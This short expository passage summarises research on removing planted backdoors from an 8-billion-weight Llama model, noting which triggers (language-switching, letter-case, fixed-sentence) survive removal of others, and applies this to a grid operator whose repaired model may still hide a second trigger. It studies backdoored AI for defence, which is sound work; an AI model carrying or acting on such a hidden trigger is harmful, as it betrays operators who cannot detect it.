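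In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor or one of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not. The two backdoors that produce fixed sentences remained almost fully effective after backdoors of other kinds were removed. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor suppressed another when both required similar changes to the model's activations. A defender could use this by planting and removing their own backdoors, as in *Backdoor Collapse*, but cannot know in advance whether the attacker's backdoor is similar enough. A backdoor that makes a coding agent run one fixed command may behave more like those that produce fixed sentences than those that change the language.

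These researchers could check every backdoor after the repair because they had planted them all, but the grid operator can check only the trigger that its examiner found. If the attacker planted a second trigger, the repaired model will pass that check even though the second trigger still works. The operator should therefore return the model to service only with the 5% limit in place.
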